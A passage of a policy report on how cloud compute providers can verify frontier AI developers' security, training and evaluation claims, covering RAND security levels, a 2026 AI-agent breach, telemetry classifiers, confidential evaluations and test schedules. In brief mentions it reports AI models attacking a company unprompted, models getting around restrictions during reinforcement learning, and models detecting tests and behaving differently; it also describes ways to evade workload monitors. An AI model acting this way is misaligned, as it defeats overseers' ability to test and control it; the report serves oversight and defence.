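### How strong an attacker

None of these documents focuses on the theft of model weights. The usual reference on that is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a system can probably resist.

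| Level | Attacker | Examples of what RAND asks for | Outside standard in RAND's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training | None of the four certificates |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Weights only on servers, review of suppliers, outside security tests | The US standards institute's rules for writing secure software |
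| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access to weights, constant attempts to break in, two independent layers of defence | NIST SP 800-171, and later the top level of the Pentagon's scheme for contractors |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from other networks, eight independent layers | Protection equal to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

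FedRAMP High is one of about 40 items RAND adds at SL4, and a firm must also have everything on the lists for SL1 to SL3. The last column therefore doesn't show that a firm with that authorization alone has reached SL4. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits can cover much of the ordinary good practice at SL1 and SL2, if the scope is right. No ordinary certificate tests whether a company could withstand the attackers at SL4 or SL5. RAND described its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so an auditor can't simply certify against them.

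Experts also disagree about what the higher levels require. The 32 people RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer that claims to have reached SL4 would therefore still have to show what it means by that.

None of the four certificates requires a cap on the rate of outgoing data, a control from the upper levels meant to slow the theft of model weights. An auditor would examine such a cap only if the company had listed it among its controls. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, and an intruder who can send data out at 1 gigabit per second needs about four and a half hours to copy 2 terabytes of weights. If the hardware caps outgoing data at 1 megabit per second, the same copy takes 185 days, more than twice as long as the example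 run. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such caps are effective and whether they disrupt legitimate work, and a cap would not stop a person from walking out with a drive.

Developers do not publicly claim a RAND level. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk estimated where the companies stand, but said this is "not publicly stated anywhere". Anthropic comes closest to claiming a level with its internal ASL-3 standard, which took effect in May 2025. Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, who are roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3. thezvi reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy extends the protection against insiders. RAND's SL4 appears in that policy only as advice to the industry.

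Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a useful precedent for providers. The company's newest model at the time did not need the stricter protections, but Anthropic began putting them in place because it expected that a coming model might. A provider would want a developer to follow the same order, starting on protections before the training run that might require them. However, Anthropic wrote the standard and judged its own compliance, and outsiders can see little of the detail. In one of its risk reports, only about two of more than a hundred pages cover the security of model weights, and they come just after an appendix that the company redacted.

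### The half that belongs to the provider

Cloud providers and their customers divide security work under an arrangement the industry calls *shared responsibility*. According to Heim and colleagues, the provider supplies the guards and cameras, updates the hardware's built-in software, disposes of old machines, separates customers from one another and runs the firewalls. The customer protects the data its jobs produce, trains its staff and decides who can access what. Providers offer tools for managing accounts and encrypting storage, often free, but the customer has to use them properly.

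A provider that asks a developer for a certificate is therefore checking a system that it partly runs itself. The usual audits are also split between the two companies. The developer's SOC 2 report often excludes the cloud host, as in the example above, while the provider's own report lists what customers must do for the provider's controls to work. Suppose that list tells customers to turn on encryption with keys that only they hold, and the developer never does. Both companies could still have clean reports, because neither auditor had to check the other company's side.

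To close that gap, the provider should produce its own evidence: a current report covering this building and cluster, a count of its employees and contractors who can reach the machines, and its list of customer duties matched line by line to the developer's controls. If another firm owns the building, as under the Anthropic Direct plan, that firm should also supply a document. The developer has an interest in seeing all this evidence, and so does a regulator or outside assessor, since the provider can hardly be an impartial judge of its own share of the controls.

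In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought that a careful provider's default measures and good practice by the customer would protect a frontier training run against most opportunistic attackers. They called the same measures "almost certainly inadequate" against well-resourced experts, such as hackers working for a state.

Attackers have improved since 2024. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help adversaries with few resources, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that models can attack a real company without anyone asking them to. An opportunist with a good model may now be able to do what once took a skilled team, so the reassuring half of the 2024 judgement is probably less reliable now.

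Defenders have a much more detailed plan than they had in 2024. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the SL5 requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written with help from security staff at AI companies and data centre operators. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. Model weights would be kept in enclaves within a network with no outside connections. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only approved, signed code.

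The provider would have to meet most of the expensive requirements. The draft calls for shielded rooms, entrances that admit one person at a time, and chips that can block access by their host computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the host's processor to do this, and chip makers' security promises generally exclude physical attacks. The single-site rule might also prevent training across distant data centres, because all but small flows of data between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives.

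Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. The example run lasts half that long, so a developer that discovered midway that its model needed SL5 could not reach it before training ended, even if everyone had prepared as the draft recommends. Nobody can add a shielded building at short notice, so the provider and developer have to settle the site's security level when they sign the contract, perhaps before construction begins.

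Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve the secure facility, so the certificate would not be independent either. In government, an outside official gives that approval.

### The intrusion of October 2026

A breach reported by the security start-up Cathedral illustrates what certificates leave out. In *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) relayed Cathedral's account that AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026), the agents used weaknesses in administration and sales products, and could reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Cathedral argued that every American company should take notice if ordinary business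 software could expose even the most advanced organisations.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Cathedral reached some business contacts and basic account records, but no source code, weights or conversations with Claude. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking its bug-bounty rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible.

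Each company stood to gain from its version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic needs its customers' trust. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft at the Washington Post's request. 凤凰网 reports that he considered the problem significant and common to all companies that connect outside applications to their systems, and thought Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

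By early 2025 Anthropic already held a SOC 2 Type II report and certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Of the certificates discussed here, ISO/IEC 27001 would have come closest to covering this path, because its reference controls include supplier security, but only if the certificate's scope included the sales and personnel systems. SOC 2 also has a criterion on managing vendors, which would have applied only if those systems were in scope. FedRAMP would normally cover only the service for government customers, and the supplier controls in ISO/IEC 42001 concern AI systems, so neither would be likely to cover ordinary office software.

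Even with the right scope, an auditor would mostly have checked that Anthropic had a procedure for vetting vendors and followed it, whereas Cathedral tried to get in. RAND includes supplier review at SL2. At SL3, it also calls for suppliers' security to match the company's own and for testers to keep trying to break in. A provider could learn more about this attack path from a recent attack test that included outside business tools than from another certificate.

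If a requirement covers only weights, the incident is fairly mild evidence. The agents did not reach any weights, and if Anthropic's account is right, its own software held up better than its vendors' did. But the messages included discussions of advanced models, and stolen know-how can help a rival build similar ones. In July, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposed a separate set of five levels for such knowledge, because it is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads, and a company can't lock it in one place like a file of weights. A provider that wants this knowledge protected has to ask for that protection separately.

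### Questions to ask of any certificate

1. **Does the scope name the systems that will hold this model's weights?** It should list the training cluster, the storage for checkpoints and the staff accounts that can open them.
2. **Which days did the auditor examine?** If months have passed since, the provider should find out who vouches for them, and label a letter from management as self-attestation.
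3. **Did the auditor test whether the controls worked?** If so, the provider should read the exceptions and ask what the developer did about each.
4. **What did the auditor leave to another company?** For every exclusion, such as the cloud host or the owner of the building, somebody should produce a document that covers it.
5. **Did anyone try to get in through outside business software?** The answer should give the date of the test and say whether the developer has fixed what the testers found.
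6. **How strong an attacker did the testers imitate?** A test at the level of an opportunist is poor evidence about a criminal syndicate, and almost none about a state.
7. **Who issued the certificate, and does the issuer confirm it?** The provider should check the issuer's accreditation or licence as well, though that won't settle whether an auditor paid by the developer was strict enough.

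## What the provider can check for itself

Besides certificates and regulators' receipts, which depend on other people's work, the compute provider has its own evidence because the run takes place on its machines. A customer can't easily alter the provider's invoices or electricity meters. Most of this evidence is about the size and timing of a job, with very little about what the model can do.

### The layers of data

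Heim and colleagues sort a provider's data into five layers, based on conversations with providers and the privacy policies of large and small firms.

| Layer | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Claim it can help confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Legal name, bank account, tax number, IP addresses | Yes | Who is signing the attestation, and who owns the company |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The size and length of the reservation |
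| Cluster telemetry | Power use, network traffic | Yes, for maintenance | Which machines work together, and whether a job has stopped |
| Node telemetry | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers collect it | The number of operations, and the broad type of work |
| Workload contents | Code, training data, model weights | No, by design | Which tests ran, what they found, what data the developer used |

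Identity data is easy to collect, but customers can falsify much of it, so the provider should compare it with company registries. Banks sometimes go further with risky clients and commission intelligence reports on their ultimate owners. A provider can investigate every customer able to reserve 100,000 chips this thoroughly because there are very few of them, though it would be excessive for someone renting one machine for an afternoon.

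Billing data is the hardest for a customer to alter, and the provider can use it to check the limits in line 7 of the sample attestation. The provider can't see chips that the same customer rents elsewhere, but it does meter the data entering and leaving the cluster. Heavy, regular traffic with another site suggests that machines there are taking part in the run.

Traffic inside the cluster helps the provider tell whether a large compute total came from one huge run or from fifty experiments, which billing data can't show. Machines training one model have to exchange results constantly. If a customer declares fifty separate experiments, the provider should see many groups of machines, with little traffic between groups.

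The provider can use power readings to help check line 9, the developer's promise to stop the run within 24 hours if a test result crosses a limit. Power use drops sharply when 100,000 chips go idle. Steady power use doesn't prove that the developer broke its promise, because it may have stopped the run and started something else.

The network data is weaker evidence for line 5, which states that the training environment has no route to the internet. A meter can show that no data has left, but it would show the same if a connection were open but unused. The provider should also check its own firewall settings, and it would still depend on the developer to disclose any connection set up in the developer's software.

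A provider can therefore check the developer's identity, the scale of the work and, with less certainty, its broad type today. It can't check that the developer ran an evaluation, what the evaluation found, or what data went into the model, because all of that is in the layer it has promised not to access.

### Telling training from other work

Checking whether a customer is training a model matters when the customer reserves a large cluster and says it will only serve finished models to the public, since a rule might exempt such customers. The provider has little reason to run this check on a developer that declares a training run.

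Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to stand out in several ways. It would use tens of thousands of chips and keep them busy at a fairly constant rate. The machines would exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside world. A provider can write these features down as simple rules or train a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort jobs into types.

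The best-known early evidence comes from the MIT Supercloud dataset, which holds technical measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Classifiers trained on it were about 95% accurate at identifying which of ten model architectures an AI job used. That task is related to the provider's, but a provider needs to know whether a job is training at all, and how large it is.

Heim and colleagues gave three reasons why such results may not carry over to commercial clusters. Researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than those of a provider's customers would be. They also used few types and sizes of hardware. And an error rate of 5% may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

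*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) deals with part of this. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop part to the B200. Once a second, they read nine standard counters, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which exposes the customer's code or data. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When they trained it on eight of the chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was over 99% accurate, whichever model they left out. Reading the counters doesn't measurably slow the job, whereas an earlier method based on detailed profiling made jobs 13 to 54 times slower.

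That partly answers the worry about hardware types, but not the one about scale. The largest machines in the study had eight chips, and all the experiments together took about 117 chip-hours, which the 100,000-chip cluster uses in about four seconds. Rahman and Tajdari also ran the jobs themselves, as the earlier researchers had.

The result also depends on counters that nobody has tampered with. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) warns that current chips offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust if the operator is determined to tamper with it. This is a smaller problem for a cloud firm checking a customer, as long as the firm controls the software that the customer's software runs on. It is a serious problem when the developer owns the chips or rents them with full control of the machine.

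A provider can use an external sensor instead of relying on the chip's own counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. They tested 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97% accuracy. Training is recognizable mainly when the chip updates the model's weights, a step that inference doesn't have.

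The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) learns what the customer's declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, rather than learning to recognise training. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate, 100,000 chips monitored separately would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a provider would have to combine the signals and respond only when many chips depart from the declared work together. The method also needs complete and honest recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

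Measuring a whole building's power would need far fewer sensors, but the evidence for this approach is weaker. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses modelled power data rather than measurements. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how tightly a power reading limits estimates of the computation that could have taken place, which it calls an open question.

Customers can also disguise training deliberately, and against some methods the classifiers had not seen before, detection fell well below these headline figures.

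Reinforcement learning may be hard to classify even when everyone is honest, because the model spends much of this phase attempting tasks, and the chips then do the same work as when the model serves the public. Heim and colleagues judged classification likely to be feasible for large-scale pre-training and inference, but did not say the same of later training. As reinforcement learning takes up more of a developer's computing, pre-training, which providers can recognise best, makes up less of what they want to know about.

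### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a provider hosts 2,000 large jobs, of which 10 are frontier training runs. Its classifier has a *sensitivity* of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the frontier runs, and a *specificity* of 95%, meaning it passes 95% of the other jobs.

- Correct flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False flags: 1,990 × 0.05 = 99.5
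- Total: 109 flags, of which fewer than 10 are right

So about one flag in eleven is correct. In general,

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

where p is the share of all jobs that are frontier training, here 0.5%.

Published figures can mislead for the same reason. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier was right 97.4% of the time when it labelled a run as training, but 62% of the runs in their data were training. A provider in this example, using a classifier with the same sensitivity (98.9%) and specificity (96.9%), would get about 71 flags, of which 14% would be correct.

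A provider gains more from narrowing down which jobs to classify than from improving its classifier. It already knows from its invoices which customers have enough chips for long enough to complete a frontier run. If only 40 of the 2,000 jobs pass that filter, including all 10 frontier runs, then a quarter of the jobs left to classify are frontier runs, up from 0.5%.

| Method | Correct flags | False flags | Share right |
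|---|---|---|---|
| 95% classifier on all 2,000 jobs | 9.5 | 99.5 | 9% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's rates on all 2,000 jobs | 9.9 | 60.9 | 14% |
| 95% classifier on the 40 largest jobs | 9.5 | 1.5 | 86% |

A program that recognises training will flag small runs as readily as large ones, a problem the filter also addresses.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier judges 30 seconds of data at a time, so a 90-day job contains 259,200 windows. If 3.06% of them were falsely flagged, an innocent customer would receive about 7,900 false flags. The provider could wait to act until, say, most of a day's windows look like training. That would remove random errors, but not those caused by legitimate work that resembles training, because they would persist all day.

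If the provider reported every flag to a regulator, about 100 innocent customers would face an inquiry. Heim and colleagues suggest instead that the provider first collect a declaration of what the customer intends to run, then compare it with the automatic classification, and follow up where the two disagree or the classifier is unsure. An email and a short explanation would then resolve most false flags. The classifier would still miss about one in 20 frontier runs, so the absence of a flag shouldn't count as proof that a customer isn't training a frontier model.

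### Proving that a test ran without seeing it

The provider can't look inside the customer's job, but it may not need to. With *confidential computing*, a trusted execution environment could run an evaluation and report the result while keeping both the model and the test secret.

Suppose the developer has saved a checkpoint on day 30, and an outside laboratory has a secret test of hacking ability. The developer won't share its weights, and the laboratory won't share its questions, because a developer that knew them could train the model to pass.

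1. The developer and the laboratory agree on a short program that loads a model, runs a test and outputs only a score. Both read the program's code.
2. Each computes a *fingerprint* of its own secret file. This is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, but from which nobody can reconstruct the contents. Both give their fingerprints to the provider.
3. The provider starts a machine with a protected area and loads the program. The chip computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
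4. The developer and the laboratory check the signature. If it comes from a genuine chip running the agreed program, each sends the key that unlocks its encrypted file.
5. Inside the protected area, the program unlocks both files, confirms that they match the fingerprints from step 2, and runs the test.
6. The chip signs a statement containing the score, the three fingerprints and a random number that the provider has just supplied. The random number prevents anyone from presenting an old result as a new one.
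7. The provider checks the signature and the fingerprints. It now knows that this test ran on this checkpoint and what the score was, and it has seen neither the weights nor the questions.

The output could be narrower still, such as "below the limit" or "above the limit". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping the output very small, because a badly designed test could otherwise leak information about the model.

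The procedure ties the score to a file, but it doesn't show that the file came from the run on the provider's cluster. A developer could submit an older, weaker model and get a genuine certificate for it. To prevent this, someone has to record the model's fingerprint when the cluster saves the checkpoint, using software that the developer can't change. Baker and colleagues consider a version of this problem unsolved, because the software has to identify which data in a chip's memory is the model, even if the developer has rearranged it.

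A developer might also run the test ten times and hand over only the best result. To prevent this, the chip could keep a count of the statements it has signed, in storage that nobody can reset, and the provider could ask for all of them. But no chip can certify that a test is informative. If a model detects the test and behaves differently during it, the chip would still sign the result.

### How far to trust the chip

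Confidential computing products already exist. Baker and colleagues list versions from Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore, and report that the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes running safety benchmarks in trusted execution environments, but says the method still depends on trusting the hardware makers.

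That trust is the weak point. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology of this kind. Earlier, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high-level security certificate. Manufacturers can often fix software remotely but usually can't fix a flaw in the chip itself. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

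These figures come from a study of agreements between rival states, and a provider's situation is easier in two ways. The developer doesn't normally have physical access to a cloud firm's machines, so it can't carry out the attacks that are hardest to prevent. The provider also needs secure hardware only for the machines that run the test, perhaps a few racks, which it could replace if someone found a flaw. The first advantage disappears when the provider and the developer are the same company. If Google tested its own model on its own machines, using chips it also designed, the results would convince few outsiders.

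The United Nations brief is similarly cautious, concluding that confidential computing can already support some kinds of verification, though probably not against everything a state can do. It found that expert estimates for the wider idea of building verification into hardware for use between states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### Proving how a model was trained

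Two kinds of proof might eventually support claims about the training itself, such as that the developer left out a dangerous dataset or that the run produced this model and no other.

The first is cryptographic and extends the procedure above to the whole run. Each chip would sign certificates recording the code and data it used and the results it produced. A developer could try to withhold a damaging certificate, but unlike most inspectors, the provider knows how much computing took place. If the certificates account for only 180 million of the example run's 216 million chip-hours, the provider can ask what happened in the rest. A limited version of such certificates exists as free software, according to Baker and colleagues. Applying it to a frontier run would require trustworthy security features on every chip in the cluster, which is much harder than securing a few racks.

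The second kind relies on repeating some of the work. The developer keeps the checkpoints, code and data from the run. A checker picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the earlier one, and sees whether the result roughly matches the later one. The match need only be rough because large clusters seldom produce exactly the same numbers twice. If the records are false, the result should not match.

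The amount of work needed depends on how small a falsehood the checker wants to catch. Suppose the developer saves 1,001 checkpoints, dividing the run into 1,000 stretches of just over two hours each.

| False stretches | Stretches repeated | Chance of catching at least one | Cost at the cluster's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 96% | $24 million to $48 million |
| 10 | 30 | 26% | $24 million to $48 million |
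| 10 | 260 | 95% | $210 million to $420 million |

Repeating 30 stretches takes 3% of the run's computing, or about 27 days on a separate cluster of 10,000 similar chips. Saving checkpoints ten times as often would make each stretch a tenth as long, so repeating 30 would take a tenth as much computing. But for a model with 2 terabytes of weights, the checkpoints would then fill at least 20 petabytes of storage.

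A developer might construct false records that pass the repetition check, so Baker and colleagues list further constraints. The run should start from numbers that the developer can show it drew at random, and take the training data in a random order. Each checkpoint should show signs of memorising the most recent training data, as real ones do. Some of these tests need so little compute that the provider could apply them to every stretch of the run, which would help to find the small falsehoods that random sampling misses.

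Experiments on these methods have been limited. Random ordering also doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data, because the later data doesn't exist until the model has learned from the earlier data. Baker and colleagues suggest that extra checks on how the model generates the data might solve this. Until they do, the method suits pre-training much better than reinforcement learning, the phase in which OpenAI's models began to get around their restrictions.

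Whoever repeats the work also needs access to the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a cluster that both sides guard, where the developer controls what leaves it and the checker controls the machines. It would be strange for a cloud firm to build one on its own, and a developer would have good reason to refuse to take part if the firm also sells competing models.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every technical obstacle they identified, but warn that much of the technology is still unbuilt or untested. Of their six approaches to verification, those closest to ready involve people rather than chips, such as protected channels for whistleblowers. A provider could write such a channel into its contract long before it could ask for a cryptographic proof of training.

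### The privacy objection

Customers put their most sensitive data on rented machines because providers promise not to look at it. In *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*), Lu (2025) argues that compulsory monitoring could force providers to break that promise. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing and let customers hold their own encryption keys, so a duty to inspect training data might force them to build a backdoor into their own encryption. A backdoor would weaken security for every other customer, including hospitals and banks that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Lu also thinks such a duty could violate American constitutional protections against unreasonable searches and compelled speech.

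Lu objects to some monitoring, but concludes that a law requiring providers to report facts from their billing records would probably survive a legal challenge. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously would be more vulnerable, because that judgment is an opinion, and the provider often can't form it without seeing the contents.

The usual reply is that nobody needs to see the contents of a job. *Metadata*, which is data about a job rather than from inside it, can confirm the job's size and type, and a protected chip can return yes-or-no answers to further questions. The technology that keeps the provider from seeing inside the job would then also produce the proof the provider needs. Lu recommends much the same combination of metadata and protected chips.

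This reply is convincing for invoices and monthly power totals, but less so for very detailed measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from chips revealed a model's design and even its weights, which the developer wants to protect. A probe that samples the current ten million times a second may be harmless if it is only used to sort jobs into three types, but dangerous if someone keeps the recordings. The provider should use the coarsest data that answers its question, which for the size of a run is usually the invoice.

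Providers can't yet deliver everything in the second half of the reply. Metadata can't show whether a model is dangerous, and yes-or-no proofs about evaluations are still at the pilot stage. Lu acknowledges that the facts that are easiest to measure without intruding may not be the ones most closely related to risk.

A frontier developer can also protect its information better than the ordinary cloud user whose privacy Lu is mainly concerned about. Its lawyers negotiate the contract, and it can agree in advance to specific checks. The contract can list each measurement, how often the provider takes it, which employees may see it and when they must delete it. It can also bar the provider's own AI teams from seeing any of the measurements. A developer renting from a competitor will probably care most about that restriction.

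## Repeating the checks while the model trains

In the running example, the developer hands over its evidence before 2 March 2027 and the run ends on 31 May. Some of the evidence will be out of date by then, even if it was all true on the first day. The test results describe an older model, and the new one gains abilities week by week. A security certificate may expire in April. The run can also last longer than planned. If the model is still improving on day 90 and the developer continues for another 30 days, the total comes to 1.04 × 10^27 operations, a third more than it declared.

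The developer may also change its safety framework, and the provider must then judge whether the change matters. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, and the median score was 18%. They found that some commitments had weakened between versions. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weakened commitment. A provider that rechecks a framework therefore needs to compare the old and new texts.

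### Calendar, compute or events

Monthly checks fall on days 30 and 60, and on day 90 if the last day counts. This schedule suits documents, because certificates and registrations expire on fixed dates. It is poor for tracking the model, because clusters perform very different amounts of computation in a month. The example cluster performs 2.6 × 10^26 operations before its first monthly check. A cluster five times as large would perform 1.3 × 10^27, the estimated total for a training run that was probably Mythos 5's.

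A schedule based on compute adjusts to the size of the cluster. With one check at 10^26 operations and another at each doubling, the example run has checks at about days 12, 23 and 46. The next would be due at about day 93, after the run ends. Doublings suit the loss curve that OpenAI fitted for GPT-4, in which the part of the loss that more compute can remove is aC^b, where C is compute. Each doubling of C multiplies that part by 2^b, so it shrinks by the same proportion between consecutive checks. The provider can also track this schedule by itself, from its own record of chip-hours.

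But the checks get further apart in time. After day 46, the example run continues for 44 days and performs almost half of its operations unchecked. The gap is worse if the run ends with reinforcement learning, when the model starts running software and attempting tasks. Suppose pre-training finishes on day 60 and reinforcement learning fills the last 30 days at 20% utilization, the most that Denain and Wu assume. Operations would then accumulate at half the earlier speed, and the fourth check would not be due until about day 125.

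Under an event-based schedule, the provider asks for a new check after a security incident, a change to the framework, a failed evaluation or the move from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The example run would certainly have a check on day 60 and might have others.

A check triggered by an event can come late, because somebody has to recognise the event first. When *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that the company had paused frontier training, about twelve weeks had passed since the first warning signs. Staff also have a reason to call an incident minor if every report sets off a round of tests. The contract should therefore describe the triggering events as plain facts, such as any connection from the training environment to the internet.

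| Schedule | Checks on the example run | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Days 30 and 60, perhaps 90 | Expired certificates, revised frameworks, changes of staff | Fast early growth, especially on larger clusters |
| Each doubling from 10^26 | About days 12, 23 and 46 | New abilities from pre-training, a run larger than declared | The second half of the run, most reinforcement learning, anything that happens during a pause |
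| By event | Day 60, plus any incidents or changes | Known incidents, failed tests, the start of reinforcement learning | Whatever nobody notices or reports |

Developers' frameworks have scheduled tests by compute, time and stage of development. According to Stelling and colleagues, Microsoft uses 10^26 operations as a trigger and tests during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests every three months and at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for better training methods. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test at every sixfold increase. Counted from 10^26, a fourfold increase falls on day 46 of the example run and a sixfold increase on day 69. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, so the whole run could fit between two reports. Under the EU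 Code of Practice, developers choose their own trigger points for lighter tests, based on time, compute or stage of development, among other things.

A provider can combine schedules. Fixed dates work well for documents, which take an afternoon to recheck, and compute thresholds work well for testing the model during pre-training. Incidents and the start of reinforcement learning should also trigger checks, and the finished model should be tested whatever the date.

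### What testing a checkpoint takes

Saving a checkpoint for testing adds almost no work, because training software already saves them regularly in case a machine fails. Copying 2 terabytes of weights to the test machines takes under three minutes over an internal link of 100 gigabits per second.

The testers then have to give the model some extra training in answering questions and using tools, because partway through pre-training it continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions. Without this training, it may fail a task even though it has the knowledge to do it. Developers also tend to make progressively smaller changes to the weights towards the end of pre-training, which improves performance. A checkpoint from day 46 may therefore look weaker than the same model would if its training were finished this way, so a result just below a limit should count as a warning.

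Automated question sets take hours. Tests in which the model works as an agent can take days, because testers need many attempts and each may be long. Trials with human volunteers take too long to complete during the training run.

Published durations for these checks vary widely. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Classifying Astra took OpenAI 25 days. An outside review of a developer's paperwork can also take months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July and came out on 5 November, 113 days later. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. If a review of a checkpoint from the first day of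 the example run took that long, its findings would arrive more than three weeks after training ended.

If training continues during a test, the results describe an earlier version of the model. The table shows how many times more compute the run has used by the time the results arrive than when the test began.

| Length of test | Operations performed meanwhile | Growth since a day-12 checkpoint | Growth since a day-46 checkpoint |
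|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 times | 1.02 times |
| 1 week | 6.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 times | 1.15 times |
| 3 weeks | 1.8 × 10^26 | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

Early in the run, the provider should ask for a short set of tests and have the testers repeat them at each checkpoint to see how fast the scores are rising. A one-week test of the day-12 checkpoint would finish before the day-23 check is due, but a three-week test would not. Longer tests become practical later, when three weeks of training changes the model less.

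Stopping the cluster for each test would be safest, but stopping for a week at each of the three doublings would lengthen the run to 111 days. The case for stopping is fairly weak during pre-training, when the model is only learning to predict text and the main danger is that someone steals the weights or uses a new checkpoint inside the company. The developer can let training continue and promise that nobody will use a checkpoint newer than the last one tested, except to train or test it.

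Reinforcement learning is different because the model acts while it learns, and OpenAI's models got around their restrictions during this phase. The run should therefore pause at the end of pre-training until the testers have results for the finished pre-trained model. In the example run, the pause lasts from day 60 to about day 67, and the chips can run the tests and other permitted work during that time.

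### Amodei's outline for a law

The most prominent proposal for checks of this kind comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements:

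- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model each time it began training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, following a defined administrative process.
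- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee would judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate and worked as described.
- **A waiting period.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
- **Pacing.** The government would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

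The risk assessment at the start of training would go out of date like any other opening check, but the evaluators could make up for this. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators inside a company can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about them and talk to staff. They might hear of an incident on the day it happens, whereas a provider that checks monthly might not learn of it for four weeks.

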